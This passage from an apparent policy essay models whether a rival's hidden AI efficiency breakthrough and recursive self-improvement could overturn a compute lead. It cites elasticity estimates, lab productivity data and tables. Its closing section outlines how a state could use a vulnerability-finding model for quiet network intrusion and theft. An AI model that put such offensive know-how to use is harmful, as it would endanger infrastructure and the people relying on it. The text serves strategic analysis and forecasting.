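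A plan to redirect compute would also need a trigger, and a hidden breakthrough makes this the hardest part. An airlift responds to a crisis that everyone can see, but officials might only suspect that a rival had a secret method. They would then have to choose between interrupting customers on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence while the rival moved ahead. A compute reserve that regularly ran rumoured methods would avoid that choice, though it would waste compute on many false leads.

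### The worked example with real figures

The next table uses the earlier rule to compare a rival's private multiplier with the other side's compute lead. The 16 to 1 ratio is between top laboratories, the 5 to 1 ratio is between countries, and the 1.5 to 1 ratio is between Google and a pooled Chinese project. The figures in months use the Institute for Progress conversion and exclude distillation.

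| China's secret multiplier | US lead 16 to 1 | US lead 5 to 1 | US lead 1.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | US ahead by 8 months | US ahead by 2 months | China ahead by 3 months |
| 10 | US ahead by 2 months | China ahead by 3 months | China ahead by 9 months |
| 100 | China ahead by 9 months | China ahead by 14 months | China ahead by 20 months |

If China developed a method that was ten times as compute-efficient, the United States would stay ahead or China would lead by nine months, depending on how each country had allocated its chips. Distillation would make a US lead less secure.

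The table shows China's lead in months, and that lead would last until American laboratories caught up. In the earlier illustration, catching up would take seven months if they learned of the method on the day it was first used. Harithas thinks the United States might discover major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen, which would bring the total to between 19 and 31 months. If the United States had five times China's national compute stock, a secret tenfold algorithmic gain would keep China about three months ahead for all that time, assuming neither side improved further. Once American laboratories were using the method at full scale, they would again be about seven and a half months ahead.

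Suppose a standing team cut the reproduction stage from three months to one, a reserve cut retraining from three months to two, and surge access cut deployment from a month to two weeks. These are optimistic guesses. For a method that American laboratories could see at once, the wait would fall from seven months to three and a half. For a method that China hid for one to two years, the total delay, including the hidden period, would fall by between a tenth and a fifth.

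## Whether a head start grows before the copy arrives

The estimates of how far ahead a secret method would put China assumed that neither side improved while American laboratories caught up. But B, the side with the secret, would keep working. It could use its better AI to speed up its AI research and find an even better method before A had copied the first. B could also use its head start for a single operation, such as breaking into A's computer networks, and keep what it gained even after A had the method.

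### How one advance could speed up the next

The usual name for this compounding is recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham wrote with eight other economists, mostly avoids the term because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. The economists' basic model, applied to B, has four steps:

1. B's new method raises its efficiency, meaning the capability it gets from each unit of compute.
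2. B trains a more capable model on the same chips.
3. The model does some of the work of B's researchers, so B's total research effort rises.
4. The extra effort produces further gains in efficiency, and B returns to step 2.

Each round adds something, but ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken an ever larger research effort. The loop therefore speeds up by itself only if

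return to research × research boost from AI × capability gain from efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The economists estimate that the return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points.

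If B doubles its efficiency, its model gains 4.5 points. If each point makes B's research about 15% more productive, those points roughly double its research effort, which doubles its efficiency again. If each point adds less than that, each round produces a smaller gain than the last and the acceleration dies out.

The economists' rough estimate of the real figure is a 9% productivity gain per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The economists think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain.

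In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They took the threefold growth in efficiency from a 2024 study. With Ho's more recent estimate of tenfold, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below 9%. But growth in research effort has probably sped up as well, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The data don't show which side of the threshold the laboratories are on.

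An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, total efficiency would only double, and further gains would have to come from the other process. The economists expect such growth spurts because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others.

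### Whether compute limits the loop

AI research requires experiments, and B has few chips to run them on. B could fill its laboratory with AI researchers and still be unable to test most of their ideas. How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. If σ is above 1, labor replaces compute well enough that adding researchers keeps raising the pace of research. If σ is below 1, the pace has a ceiling no matter how many researchers B adds.

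Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 company-year observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies' compute per employee rose much faster than the relative price of compute fell. That gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labor good substitutes.

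Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of the largest models. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. With this adjustment, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a loop on fixed compute can explode only if ideas get easier to find over time, which they think is implausible. The same 27 data points can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on whether the estimate allows for the growth of the largest models.

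Another weakness in the data is that Whitfill and Wu assumed every company's research compute was a third of its training compute every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An incorrect ratio does little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu accept that a changing ratio could badly distort the second estimate.

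Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply over ten years. Progress should have slowed if these experiments were the real limit, but it did not.

Forethought's main contribution is a calculation of the ceiling. Its formula gives labor and compute equal weight, holds the number of chips fixed and lets the number of AI researchers grow without limit. The ceiling is then proportional to the number of chips, so a chip shortage lowers it. The table converts Forethought's figures to σ, adds a side with a sixteenth of A's compute and gives each pace as a multiple of A's present pace.

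| σ | Fastest pace with A's compute | Fastest pace with a sixteenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 0.35 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 2 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 1 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Sceptics at Epoch AI had used a σ of about 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, to argue that the loop would soon die out. If that estimate held for AI, B could never reach even half of A's present pace with its old methods. At 0.83, B could reach twice A's present pace, but A could reach 32 times its present pace once it had automated its own research.

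If B's secret method cut the compute needed for every experiment to a tenth, B would have the equivalent of ten-sixteenths of A's compute until A copied it. At a σ of 0.83, B's maximum research pace would rise from 2 to 20 during that time. This is the dangerous case for the hedge, because A might still be doing research at the old speed.

Forethought thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. The factory studies mostly observed changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, so they are weak evidence for the effect of adding millions of AI researchers. They also measured the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers might be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. A small survey that Forethought cites asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times as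 fast.

Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks such an explosion is unlikely but still gives it about a 15% chance. His main doubt is that models of the loop attribute to researchers some progress that came from larger training runs. Methods such as the transformer produced large gains because companies kept scaling them up, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't do. This objection applies more strongly to B than to A.

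People can be the bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on research capacity for a laboratory with unlimited compute:

limit = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − s))

L is human research labor, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and s, which is below 1, measures how well research tasks can substitute for one another. If s is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, the limit is 4 times what the humans could do alone. If AI can do 90% of them, it is 100 times. The formula doesn't include compute, so while people are the bottleneck, A's extra chips won't make its research faster than B's, provided B has enough chips to reach the limit. To pull ahead, A would need more researchers or a larger share of automated tasks.

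### What the laboratories' own figures show

Anthropic already has a bottleneck of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint, because people can't check Claude's output as fast as Claude produces it. According to figures the economists cite, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though, and technical workers surveyed by METR put their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times.

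Anthropic also compared its own models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Research judgment is closer to what the loop requires, since choosing the right experiment matters most when compute is scarce.

Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI's figures on how much its median researcher uses coding agents, measured by their daily cost. The figure was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI was already using the model for research before outsiders could try it, as B would during the hidden period.

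An independent test by METR, described by The Decoder, found less dramatic gains. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human work. Six AI models then tried to improve an already heavily optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. They found some improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

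*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the low apples and leaves the rest to people. If B's AI works this way, B gets a jump early in its head start but little compounding afterwards, and A can make the same easy gains once it has a comparable model. However, the test used one small training problem, and a more capable model might find harder improvements too.

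Automation would also help the copier. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored near the maximum fifteen months later. An American laboratory that obtained B's code could presumably use the same skill to shorten the reproduction stage. The benefit would be smaller if it had only a rumor.

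### Why the side with more compute might win an automated race

The AI Futures Project argues that automated research favors the United States because it makes compute the scarce input. Its forecasters imagined AI systems that expand the pool of research talent a thousandfold, each as productive as the best human researchers. In their model, progress speeds up only 25-fold because the number of chips for experiments stays the same. They conclude that it would barely matter if China had two to four times as much human talent. They also point out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

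The conclusion about talent is too strong. If the same relationship held at smaller scales, two to four times the talent would make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The AI Futures Project expects the leading American project to have 15 to 20% of the world's compute and a pooled Chinese project to have 10%, which is a lead of 1.5 to 2 times. Talent could offset a good part of that lead, but it could hardly offset one of 16 to 1.

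Its forecast also depends on timing. The forecasters expect the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when China would still be short of good chips. If it came in the 2030s, they think China would be in a strong position.

Secrecy also makes the loop harder to run for a rival that hides its breakthrough. The AI Futures Project expects a security crackdown to slow research, since many researchers would quit if a government confined them to a military base without phones. A secret project also can't sell its AI to the public, so it forgoes the revenue that, in the economists' fuller model, pays for more chips and data. A government could replace that revenue from its budget, but export controls would still limit how many advanced chips it could buy.

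Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds that an AI needs real problems to become good at solving problems in general, and that these come only from slow contact with the world. If he is right, B's hidden system might become excellent at AI research but remain ordinary at much else. The economists also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. They expect narrow acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and software. Because hacking relies on software skills, this would do little to reassure a state worried about it.

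### A rival whose pace doubles

Suppose A needs six months to copy B's method, and B's research runs at twice the normal pace from the first day. B makes a year of normal progress in those six months, while A makes six months' worth. A then switches all its chips to the copied method and matches the original breakthrough, but B is still six months of normal progress ahead in methods.

Six months of progress multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 1.7 at RAND's rate, which halves required compute every eight months, and by 3.2 at Ho's rate of ten times a year. A's compute lead has to be larger than whichever factor applies.

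| A's compute lead | Effective lead after copying, RAND's rate | Effective lead after copying, Ho's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | A, 9.5 to 1 | A, 5.1 to 1 |
| 5 to 1 | A, 3 to 1 | A, 1.6 to 1 |
| 1.5 to 1 | B, 1.1 to 1 | B, 2.1 to 1 |

A 5 to 1 lead is therefore enough at either rate, but a 1.5 to 1 lead, like Google's over a pooled Chinese project, is too small at both.

Whether the gap keeps growing depends on why B sped up. If the original method was responsible, A's research speeds up too and the gap stops growing. If B has some other advantage that A never copies, the gap keeps growing until A is using methods six months old. B makes a year of normal progress in those six months, so A would need a compute lead of more than 2.8 to 1 at RAND's rate or 10 to 1 at Ho's.

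No fixed compute lead is enough if the loop keeps accelerating B's progress. Suppose B's pace doubles every six months while A still copies each method six months late. In the second half-year, B makes two years of normal progress, a factor of 8 at RAND's rate. In the third, it makes four years of normal progress, a factor of 64. A sixteenfold lead would hold for a year and then fail. At Ho's rate, it would fail in the second half-year, when B's advantage would reach 100-fold.

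The example assumes that B starts at A's pace, which favors B. With far fewer chips, B would probably make slower progress on its own, and A would be using AI in its research too. A large compute lead should therefore survive one doubling. Repeated doublings would overcome it, but there is little evidence that B could manage those on few chips.

### Damage that a copy can't undo

A feedback loop needs a steady supply of compute, but a single operation against a chosen target may need much less. Anthropic cites Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws without human help and combine several into one attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American critical infrastructure.

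The best public evidence of the danger is the security bugs that Firefox's developers fixed with early access to the model. An attacker who had the model first could have found them too. Firefox is one unusually well-maintained program, so this doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do to a power grid or a bank, but older and less closely watched software is unlikely to be more secure.

When A gets a comparable model, it can find and repair the remaining flaws, but it can't recover secrets that B has copied. It may also struggle to prove that B left no backdoors. If the stolen secrets included A's unpublished methods, A's compute lead would be worth less even after the copy, because B would have both sides' research.

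If B launched a conspicuous attack, such as shutting down a port or emptying bank accounts, A would realize that B had something new and start looking for it. B would do better to steal quietly and let A blame ordinary hackers, much as Britain sent out aircraft so that Germany would think they had found its supply convoys. Quiet theft would also let B use its secret while continuing to build on it.

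Public leads in this skill may be short, as Z.ai's unverified claim to have matched Mythos 5 suggests. But even a few months would be enough for an operation B had prepared in advance. The chips A bought as a hedge would reduce the damage only if A had already used them to search its own networks with its best models.
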